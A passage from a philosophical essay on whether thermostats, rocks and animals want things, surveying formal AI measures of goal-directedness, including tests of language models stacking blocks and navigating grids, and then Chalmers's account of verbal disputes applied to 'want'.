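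| Theory | Rock | Thermostat | Wasp | Rat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to bring p about | yes, if rolling is acting | yes | yes | yes | a woman with a stutter desires to stutter |
| Disposition to act on beliefs about how to get p | no | no, but perhaps with a timer | unclear | yes | newborns are doubtful, and the nervous tennis player wants to double-fault |
| Biological function (Millikan, Papineau) | no | only if design or copying gives it the right function | yes | yes | an exact duplicate of Nora wants nothing |
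| State shaped by learning (Dretske) | no | no | unclear | yes | inborn wants don't count |
| Source of reward in learning (Schroeder) | no | no, but perhaps if it learns | unclear | yes | wanting need not involve action or feeling |
| Disposition to pleasure (Strawson) | no | no | unknown | probably | we can't tell what something wants without knowing what it feels |
| Belief in or appearance of goodness | no | no, on a strict view of belief | probably not | doubtful | infants and rats may want nothing |
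| Attention to reasons (Scanlon) | no | no | probably not | doubtful | it leaves out wants that draw attention in other ways |
| Enough of the usual signs | no | probably not | partly | yes | nobody has said how much is enough |

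## Can goal-directedness be measured?

On most theories of desire, a system either has desires or doesn't. One theory allows for degrees by counting the usual signs of wanting, but it doesn't settle how many signs are enough. Several AI researchers have instead tried to calculate goal-directedness, the degree to which an outcome that a system tends to bring about explains what the system does. These calculations don't measure feeling, so a system could score highly and still lack desires on, for example, Strawson's theory.

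### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built their measure on Dennett's stances. We can describe a system as a device, by giving a rule for how it responds to each input, or as an agent, by giving a goal and assuming that the system usually does what best serves it. The measure compares how well the two kinds of description predict what the system did:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

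M_g is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions, and M_d is its probability under the device descriptions. This is Bayes' rule when the two kinds of description are considered equally likely at the start.

M_g is an average over many possible goals, and M_d an average over many possible rules. In the most general version, a description that takes n yes-or-no answers to specify has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ in its average. The utility function we made to fit a thermostat's policy took 97 answers, so it would have almost no weight. The natural goal, a room between 70°F and 74°F, and the natural rule, to heat below 70°F and cool above 74°F, each take about 11. Orseau and colleagues likewise judge that the agent and device descriptions of a thermostat are about equally simple. The thermostat's probability of being an agent should therefore be near one half, which means that neither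 description is clearly better. The probability doesn't express doubt about what is inside, so an engineer who had taken the thermostat apart could get the same number.

A falling stone scores lower than a thermostat. If we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. A rock rolling downhill is a harder case. "It wants to be as low as possible" and "it rolls down whatever slope it is on" are about equally short and usually predict the same thing, so the rock might score near one half, like the thermostat. The slope rule predicts better only when the rock gets stuck in a ravine.

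Something can count as an agent on this measure even if it only reacts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained a network that could choose good moves from the current position without searching ahead. To describe that network as a device, we would have to list an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, so it is much simpler to say that it wants to win at Go.

Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version of the measure in a grid world, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions allow the triangle to respond only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. There are six kinds of square and four possible last moves, so a device description specifies how the triangle tends to move in each of 24 contexts. The agent descriptions assume that the triangle takes the best route to one of the balloons but makes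 mistakes at some unknown rate. In the table, lower scores mean better predictions, and a difference of 2.3 means that one kind of description made the path ten times as probable as the other did.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
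| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, slightly |

The triangle that changed balloons scored as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for an occasional change of goal. Without this, its agent score was 92.1, and the device description scored better. The wall-follower had no real chance of scoring as an agent, because the list of possible goals contained only the four balloons and not avoiding walls, which one might say is what it wants.

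### Ten steps toward a balloon

We can work out a simple case by hand. Suppose that the triangle takes ten steps across empty squares, all in the same direction, and that each is the only best step toward the red balloon. An observer who assumes that red is the goal, but knows nothing about how often the triangle makes mistakes, gives the first step a probability of 1/2. After seeing one correct step, she gives the next 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. Multiplied together, these come to 1/11. Red is only one of four equally weighted goals, so

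M_g = 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44

An observer who treats the triangle as a device has to learn which of four moves it makes in this context. She gives the first move a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. The product is

M_d = (3! × 10!) / 13! = 1/286

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore

(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

This leaves out the three other goals, which could only add to M_g. It also treats the first step like the rest, although that step follows no earlier move and so has its own context. If we count that step separately, M_d falls to 1/4 × 1/220, or 1/880, and the probability of agency rises to about 0.95.

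An object that slid across ice straight into the red balloon would get the same result, and a longer slide would make agency seem more likely. For n steps the odds in favour of agency are (n + 2)(n + 3) to 24, which is 6.5 to 1 after ten steps and about 115 to 1 after fifty. This happens because the device descriptions have no built-in rule that the object keeps going, so that pattern has to be learned from the steps themselves. If we set aside a tenth of the weight for the rule "keep going the same way", that rule predicts every step after the first with certainty. The first step still has a probability of 1/4, so M_d is then at least 1/40, and the probability of agency after ten steps drops from 0.87 to below one half. The result therefore depends heavily on which rules we thought of in advance.

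The general version avoids that choice by including every rule a computer could follow, with more weight for shorter programs. But one of those programs can work out the best action for any goal we give it. Adding that program turns any agent description into a device description, and because the program has a fixed length, the evidence for agency can never exceed a certain limit, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest favouring rules that are quick to compute. But then everything may look like an agent, because the agent descriptions aren't penalised for the computation that planning requires, so they add an extra penalty on goals. These repairs are reasonable, but none of them is based on the system we are trying to measure.

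### If actions had different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one way to tell an agent from a sliding object. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does count as one, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

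Kenton and colleagues work through a small case in which a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, so that trying to go left gives it a 0.7 chance. A mouse that wants cheese will start trying to go left once it has had enough trials to notice the change, but one that merely has a habit of going right will not. Kenton and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses such experiments to work out which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

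Chalmers also asked what a system would have done in other circumstances, but a thermostat passes his test because it would have responded if the room had cooled sooner. Kenton and colleagues keep the room the same and change what the heater does. If someone modified the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold and make the room colder, so by their definition it is not an agent.

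But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have wired the thermostat differently. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore form a system that does adapt, and that system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems built by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. After training, the program's policy is usually frozen and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. But if the actions had had those effects during training, the training process would have produced a different policy, so the agent is the whole training system. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

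This fits the suspicion that "the thermostat wants the room at 70°F" is often about the householder or the engineer. But if a plumber chose the rock in the pipe because it fitted, she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. Awkwardly, the rock and the plumber together then count as an agent too, and the rock's part in that agent looks much like the thermostat's. The definition distinguishes a rock that somebody chose from one that rolled into the pipe by chance.

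A slightly better thermostat would qualify without help if it could detect that the room keeps getting colder after it switches the heater on, and then swap the two connections. That would take very little extra machinery. The definition also requires that the system have a way to detect the change, since even a person would keep pressing the wrong switch until she noticed. A bimetallic strip can't detect that the heater now cools, so we can't tell whether it is unable to adapt or only lacks the information. The distinction may not matter, because a system that could never learn what its actions do can't be choosing them for their effects.

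### How much a goal helps us predict

Two years later, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score to replace the yes or no of *Discovering Agents*. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a policy π and a utility function U,

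MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log (1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, s is the information available to the system, d is the action it takes, and k is the number of available actions, so random guessing gives each action probability 1/k. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

The policies π* are predictions of how a system that pursued U would behave at different levels of competence. For each level of success at U, from the worst possible to the best, π* is the policy that reaches that level while being otherwise as random as possible. With a single decision it has the form

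π*(d | s) = e^(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ e^(β E[U | d′, s])

where the sum is over all the available actions d′. When β is 0, the prediction is that the system acts at random. As β grows, the prediction comes closer to always choosing the best action. The measure uses whichever β predicts the real system best, so a clumsy system can still get some credit for pursuing a goal.

The constant utility function, which made every policy optimal, scores zero on this measure. If U is always 5, each of two available actions has a predicted probability of e^(5β) / (e^(5β) + e^(5β)), which is 1/2 whatever β is. This is no better than guessing, so the score is log (1/2) − log (1/2) = 0. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system has a positive score for a goal it can't affect.

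Now take a simplified thermostat that can only switch the furnace on or leave it off. The room is cold half the time and warm half the time. Heating a cold room brings it into range, and heating a warm one pushes it out. Let U be 1 if the room ends up in range and 0 otherwise. The thermostat heats exactly when the room is cold, so as β grows, π* predicts its action with a probability approaching 1. Its score is

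log 1 − log (1/2) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

This is the highest possible score for one decision between two actions. A thermostat that chose correctly only 80% of the time would score about 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two scores for a mouse that moves toward its cheese every time and one that does so 80% of the time.

If the thermostat's contact sticks and the furnace runs all the time, it does the right thing only when the room happens to be cold. Assuming that its goal is to keep the room in range predicts its behavior no better than guessing, so it scores zero for that goal. A rock that can do only one thing also scores zero, since k is 1 and log 1 − log 1 = 0. As with Dennett's lectern, we can already predict what the rock will do without assuming it has a goal.

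So far the scores match what most people who think thermostats have goals would say. But the rock scores zero because we gave it only one action. Suppose we treat the direction in which it rolls as a decision between left and right, put it on slopes that descend to the left as often as to the right, and make U higher when it ends up lower. The rock always rolls downhill, so it scores 0.69. The formula doesn't define what counts as a decision, so we again need another reason to exclude the rolling rock, such as that no separate part of it controls where it goes.

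A miswired thermostat, which heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones alone, also scores 0.69 on the goal of keeping the room in range. This is because β can be negative, in which case the formula predicts that a system will choose the worst action, as this thermostat always does. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because consistent failure is no more likely than consistent success to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes it can make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

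They tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward it. They first made the agent act at random more and more often. Its score for the intended task fell from 2.4, when a tenth of its moves were random, to almost zero when most were. They then kept the agent's policy optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. An easy goal gives less evidence of goal-directedness because many systems would reach it without trying. For the same reason, a thermostat set to keep a room between 0°F and 120°F would score very low.

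When MacDermott and colleagues let the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, the MEG score stayed between 32 and 36 as the task got easier. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed toward them. By the same reasoning, a thermostat gets the same score for keeping its strip off its contacts as for keeping the room warm, as long as the strip and the room are at the same temperature. Only an unusual situation, such as a lamp beside the strip, would distinguish the two goals, but MEG is calculated from the situations the system ordinarily encounters.

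MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Given a large enough set of utility functions, any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They therefore think that measuring how far a language model is directed toward the text it writes would tell us little. They conclude that the score is evidence of goal-directedness, but that a low score may only mean we didn't measure what the system is actually pursuing.

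### Is a measure that depends on a frame arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that every such measure faces this problem. They start from a common definition of agency, in which an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that we can't check any of these four conditions without making choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

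Whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which causes we count as part of it. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. We can also draw a thermostat's boundary around the strip alone or include the furnace, and the thermostat supplies its own energy only if we include the furnace. A bird clearly flaps its own wings, while it sounds odd to say that a wall struck by a wrecking ball performed the action of falling over, but any formal test of the difference has to start from a list of variables that somebody chose. MacDermott and colleagues make this complaint about *Discovering Agents*, whose algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only if we label certain variables as mechanisms.

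Abel and colleagues repeat the point that any behaviour fits some utility function. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of outputting 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a principle to dismiss such goals, such as a preference for simple or useful goals, and that principle is part of the frame.

Definitions of adjusting also vary. A thermostat adjusts in the sense that it does different things at different temperatures, but it always follows the same rule. This is why it gets the maximum score on MEG but fails the test in *Discovering Agents*. Under MEG, responding to the temperature is enough, whereas *Discovering Agents* requires a change in how the thermostat responds. The two papers don't disagree about what a thermostat will do.

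Abel and colleagues' examples show that we have to choose a frame, but not that the choice is arbitrary, as they claim. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger seated on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 80 miles an hour relative to the track. Speedometers are still useful, because once we have picked a frame, the speed is a matter of fact, and a simple formula converts it to the speed in any other frame. There is no such formula for agency, and Abel and colleagues say that even frames have yet to be defined mathematically. So the comparison with physics is only a partial defense of the measures.

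Some frames are still better than others. Abel and colleagues mention that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Supposing that a rock wants to convince people that it is a rock tells us nothing about what it will do when we push it. If we suppose that a thermostat is keeping the room above 70°F, we can predict that it will run the furnace for longer when someone opens a window. Frames that pass this test may still give different answers about the thermostat, but it would be hard to find one that ranks a rock above a person in goal-directedness.

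Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the model used to observe it. Several of their arguments vary the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If the grid has no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese can't do better than one that wanders. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, all policies are again equally good. If we replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move, its behavior can't reveal the craving.

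MEG is zero in all three cases if we model them in the obvious way. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That seems harmless for the stone, since nobody has reason to think it wants cheese. It is more serious for a mouse searching an empty grid, which raises the same difficulty as Perry's search for a missing pin. However hard the mouse looks, it scores zero for getting cheese. To give it any credit, we would have to take into account its belief that there is cheese.

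Another argument is that the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or only the protein. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Further tests can rule out some of these descriptions, much as experimenters found out whether a rat was pressing a lever for the pellet, but no finite number of tests will rule out every alternative. This makes it hard to say exactly what a system wants, but it is less of a problem for a score, which only has to measure how strongly the system's behaviour is directed toward some goal of roughly that kind.

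They also point out that the standard models assume a single agent. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and each chooses based on what it expects the other to do, we have to work out what each expects the other to expect. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical obstacle to measuring goal-directedness in systems that interact with people or with one another, though it doesn't arise for a thermostat alone in a house.

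Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can find a system's goal by looking inside it, because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, and a goal may not be entirely inside. For example, a mouse may have learned to look for cheese while noticing only that it is looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. When there was enough data to judge its performance, the program did no better than chance. Both tasks were artificial problems of sorting points into two groups, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the failure might lie in the program they used. The experiment shows that a goal can be hard to read from a network's weights, though the weights may still contain it.

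They accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful if people state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. But they write that if we probe for intentional behaviour, "we will of course find instances of it", which is too strong. MEG gives zero when we test a thermostat with a stuck contact for the goal of a warm room. Once somebody has chosen the variables, the system's behaviour can disprove the hypothesis that it has a particular goal, and that is a large part of what people want from an objective measure.

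### Language models that stack blocks

Researchers have begun to take similar measurements of language models. A model may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't use the abilities that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this formula:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

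R is how well the model did on average, R₀ is how well it would have done by acting at random, and R_c is how well it would have done by making full use of its abilities. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, when random choices would give 14 cm and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, its score is (17 − 14)/(18 − 14) = 3/4. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are weak.

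To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues broke each task into parts and tested the model on each part separately. In one task the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. There were three, four or five blocks to choose from, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors there to simulate how tall a tower it could have built if it had measured as carefully in the main task. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building the towers while random events disrupted some of the moves.

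They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. All of them took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with some exceptions, on a further test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

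All of these models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. The method assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. A model could also score low because it was pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short, which developers may have trained it to do. Everitt and colleagues compare this to how animals trade off what they are doing against saving energy.

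The formula gives odd results for simple objects. A working thermostat does everything it can to keep the room in range, so it presumably scores 1, higher than most of the language models. It scores this well because it can do so little that it has no abilities it could fail to use, whereas a language model can measure a block nine times or only once. A rock can do only one thing, so acting at random is the same as making full use of its abilities, and its score is 0/0.

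### Acting on a mistaken map

Everitt and colleagues examined only the models' behaviour, while Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

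In open grids every move the model made was a best move, but in mazes only 66.6% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout and not to some accidental feature of it. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. This is some evidence that the model wasn't pursuing exactly the goal it had been given.

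They then trained a small network to predict the contents of each grid square from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The network was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was worse at finding walls. Arghal and colleagues treated the resulting map as the model's beliefs about the grid, and asked whether those beliefs explained the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were best moves on the decoded map. McCarthy drew the same distinction when he asked whether his thermostat had a false belief or had tried to turn off the water and failed. A model that takes the best route on a mistaken map is pursuing its goal, even though it would score lower on a measure based only on the real grid.

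The 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. There are only four moves, and sometimes two are equally good, so even a map unrelated to the model's choices would make some of its mistakes look sensible. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, by about 87% to 82.5% on average. If the model were acting on exactly this map, we would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues think the difference arises because they reduced an imprecise picture of where things are to single squares, and the fit improved when they allowed for several possible positions.

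It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information the researchers found. To test this, they replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all the layers of the network at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect. In a thermostat, by comparison, we can bend the strip with a finger and watch the furnace start, which shows that the strip's position controls what the thermostat does.

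## Is the disagreement about thermostats only about a word?

Two people can agree about how every part of a thermostat works and still disagree about whether it wants the room at 70°F. Learning more about the thermostat seems unlikely to settle the question. They may suspect that they are only using the word "want" differently. Philosophers call this kind of disagreement a verbal dispute.

### The man and the squirrel

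The best-known example comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture by the philosopher William James published in 1907. On a camping trip, James returned from a walk to find his companions arguing about an imaginary squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man on the other side hurries round the tree, trying to see it. The squirrel moves just as fast, always keeping the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but does he go round the squirrel? The campers were evenly split, and each side wanted James's vote.

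James told them the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". If going round means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel always keeps its belly toward him. Most of the campers thought this settled the matter. One or two called it an evasion and said they had meant plain English "round".

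David Chalmers, who answered Putnam about the rock, turned James's answer into a general method. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), he calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the sentence only because they disagree about what a word in it means. The parties don't have to mean different things by the word. Suppose all the campers intend "go round" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and half of them are wrong about what that is. That half has said something false, but all the campers still agree about where the man and the squirrel went.

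On this account, whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it and what else they believe, as well as on the words they use. The campers could have had a real dispute over the same words if half of them had thought that the squirrel stayed still. Likewise, an argument about thermostats could be verbal between some people and real between others.

It is often hard to tell whether two people mean the same thing by a word, since few of us can define the words we use. Chalmers therefore proposed a test that doesn't require definitions:

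1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Using the words that remain, look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal. If they can't, it probably was.

Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if settling the first, either way, would lead reasonable people to settle the second. Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using that word and will probably still disagree about whether he used the knife. Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to find anything about Pluto to disagree about if they stop using "planet". They might still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but Chalmers doesn't count that, because it affects what they say about Pluto only by affecting how they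 use "planet".

### Banning "want"

Suppose that Clara says the standard thermostat wants the room at 70°F, and Hugh says it doesn't want anything. We ban "want", along with "desire", "goal", "prefer" and "try". Clara and Hugh, who have both seen inside a thermostat, can still agree on all of this:

- when the room falls below 70°F, the strip touches a contact and the furnace starts
- the furnace will run for longer if someone leaves a window open
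- if someone cuts the wire, the room will get cold, although the strip and the furnace still work
- a lamp beside the strip will keep the furnace off while the room freezes
- if the gas runs out, the strip will go on pressing against its contact, and the thermostat will do nothing else about the cold
- an engineer designed the device to keep rooms warm, and a householder set the dial

Clara may have meant only that the thermostat keeps bringing the room back to 70°F, using a part that responds to the cold, and Hugh only that it has no beliefs about how to warm a room. If each accepts what the other meant, their dispute was verbal. The philosopher Eli Hirsch suggested a similar check. We can imagine one town where everybody uses "want" as Clara does and another where everybody uses it as Hugh does. If Clara and Hugh would agree that people in both towns speak truly about their thermostats,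 then they don't disagree about thermostats.

Another pair might still disagree, for example about what else the thermostat will do. Suppose it is a sealed plastic box and neither of them knows how it works. Clara says it wants the room warm because she expects it to switch on the electric heater in the hall if the furnace fails. Hugh expects it to do nothing. They can state this disagreement without the banned words and settle it by turning off the gas to the furnace.

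They might also disagree about whether the strip represents the room as cold. Since "represents" may be causing the same trouble as "want", Chalmers would have them ban that word too and repeat the test. They would then agree about what makes the strip bend and why the engineer chose it, and it is hard to see what else they could disagree about. With a rat, experimenters can also test whether it presses the lever because it values the pellet, so a dispute about representation can be substantive there even if it is only verbal for a thermostat.

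Feeling is a harder case. Suppose Clara thinks that the thermostat finds 67°F unpleasant. If we ban "unpleasant", and then "feel", "experience" and "conscious", she can no longer state her view, but she and Hugh still disagree. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, meaning a real disagreement about something we can't explain in more basic terms. His example is two people who agree about everything else to do with mice but disagree about whether mice are conscious. Dennett would deny that this is a bedrock dispute, because he argues that once we know what a system can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty.

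Clara might defend "want" in the same way, saying that the thermostat wants the room warm in a sense she can't explain further. Chalmers thinks this defence rarely works. If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle, but one insists that it isn't a car, we don't assume she has noticed a deeper fact. Unless Clara means a feeling, wanting seems more like being a car than like being conscious, because most theories explain wanting in terms of action, learning, attention or function.

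Finally, they might disagree about whether the thermostat has interests, in which case a cold room would be bad for it and we ought to take that into account. Chalmers thinks that "ought" is also bedrock, because two people can agree about all the non-moral facts of a case and still really disagree about what someone ought to do.

Searle and McCarthy agreed about how thermostats work, and nothing suggests that they would have predicted different behavior from one or that McCarthy thought it felt the cold. Their dispute over whether a thermostat has beliefs therefore looks largely verbal. But they also disagreed about whether a theory of belief explains more if it covers the simplest systems, and they could have argued about that without asking whether a thermostat really believes anything.

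### Getting more out of a word than went in

A permissive definition of desire does no harm as long as people remember how little it requires. The trouble starts when someone gets a word accepted in its weak sense and then draws conclusions that follow only from the strong sense. Here is a short example:

1. The thermostat wants the room at 70°F.
2. If something wants an outcome and its usual method fails, it will look for another.
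3. So if the furnace fails, the thermostat will look for another way to heat the room.

Each premise sounds acceptable to someone who has agreed to talk about thermostats this way, but the conclusion is false. We can find the mistake with a version of Chalmers's test that numbers the two senses of "want". Let "want₁" mean keeping something at or near a certain state using a part that responds to changes. Let "want₂" mean being disposed to do whatever one believes would bring about the outcome. The first premise is true of want₁, and the second is at least roughly true of want₂. If both premises are about want₁, the second is false, because the thermostat is a counterexample. If both are about want₂, the first is false, because the thermostat has no beliefs about how to heat a room.

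We can repair the argument by keeping to want₁ throughout:

1. The thermostat wants₁ the room at 70°F.
2. If something wants₁ a state, it will make up for the kinds of disturbance that its mechanism can detect and correct.
3. So if someone opens a window, the thermostat will run the furnace for longer.

This argument is sound if the furnace is powerful enough, but nobody would find it surprising. To reach the original conclusion, we would have to show that the device wants₂ a warm room, as Dennett's improved thermostat might. That takes evidence about what the device can do, which we don't get by having someone agree that it "wants" something.

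Someone can also make the opposite mistake, insisting that a heating system doesn't really want anything and concluding that it won't keep burning gas all night with a window open. He has denied that it wants in the demanding sense (want₂) and wrongly inferred that it doesn't want in the permissive sense (want₁) either. Critics of the arguments for AI risk have similarly said that those arguments shift between senses of "intelligence".

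Philosophers of science once had the same trouble with the word "confirm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, explains that Carl Hempel combined several plausible assumptions about confirmation and derived the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap traced the problem to two senses of the word. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

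E confirms₁ H if P(H | E) is above some high threshold

E confirms₂ H if P(H | E) > P(H)

Evidence confirms₁ a hypothesis H if H is likely given the evidence, and confirms₂ H if it makes H more likely than it was before. If the threshold for "likely" is 90%, an alarm that raises the probability of a burglary from 1% to 10% confirms₂ that there is a burglar but doesn't confirm₁ it. Some of Hempel's assumptions are true only in the first sense and others only in the second, so the absurd result no longer follows once we distinguish the two.

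### Could there be a fact about what desire really is?

Hugh may not accept that he and Clara were only arguing about a word. He may say that desire is a real thing in nature, that scientists are finding out what it is, and that a thermostat either has it or doesn't, whatever anybody means by "want". Schroeder's comparison of desire with water supports him. Before anyone knew chemistry, two people could disagree about whether a clear liquid was water, and one of them would be wrong.

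Millikan raises this kind of objection when she says that she is explaining what meaning really is, not analysing our concept of it. Chalmers thinks she would make her point better by saying that she doesn't care what meaning is either, only about what can explain certain things. In the same way, Schroeder could say that a system for learning from rewards explains why action, pleasure and attention go together in animals. If that is true, it is an important discovery whether or not we call the system desire. Clara can accept the discovery, agree that her thermostat has no such system, and still say that the thermostat wants the room warm.

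This reply is convincing for the thermostat because we already know how it works. When we know less, a dispute over what has desires can also be a dispute about what we will find. If the signs of wanting have a common cause, finding that cause in an unfamiliar animal would give us reason to expect those signs. Two biologists who disagree about whether the animal wants food may be disagreeing about whether it can learn a new way to get food. But they could state that disagreement without using "want", so the case fits Chalmers's test.

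Hugh might argue instead that the word matters because of what we do with it. Chalmers agrees that some verbal disputes are important. In a Monty Python sketch, a man pays for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he has had what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument. It can also matter a great deal whether people call something "torture", even when they agree about what happened. We usually say "want" of someone who can be disappointed and whose wishes we might have to consider, so Clara and Hugh can have a real disagreement about whether people should use the word for thermostats. Chalmers calls this a question in the ethics of terminology, a phrase he takes from Charles Peirce. Studying the strip won't answer it, because it is a question about how the word affects people.

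We also use "want" to explain what people do, and one could argue that only a state that plays this explanatory role is really a desire. Chalmers suggests listing the roles we would like such a state to play and seeing what can play each one. The thermostat's strip and contacts can explain why the room returns to 70°F after someone opens a window, but not why anyone would order fuel before the tank runs dry, which takes something more like Nora's desires and beliefs. Once we know this, Chalmers thinks, little depends on which of the two states we call the real desire. He allows that one of a word's roles may be much more important than the others but suspects that this is rare. Someone who thinks this is true of "want" would have to say which role matters most, and the rival theories of desire disagree about that.

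### Replacing the word

Some researchers would rather replace an unclear concept than argue about it. Carnap called this "explication" and gave four criteria for a good replacement, which Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, sets out:

- similarity: we can use the new concept in most of the cases where we used the old one
- precision: there are explicit rules for using it
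- fruitfulness: it helps us state many general truths, such as scientific laws or theorems
- simplicity: it is no more complicated than it has to be

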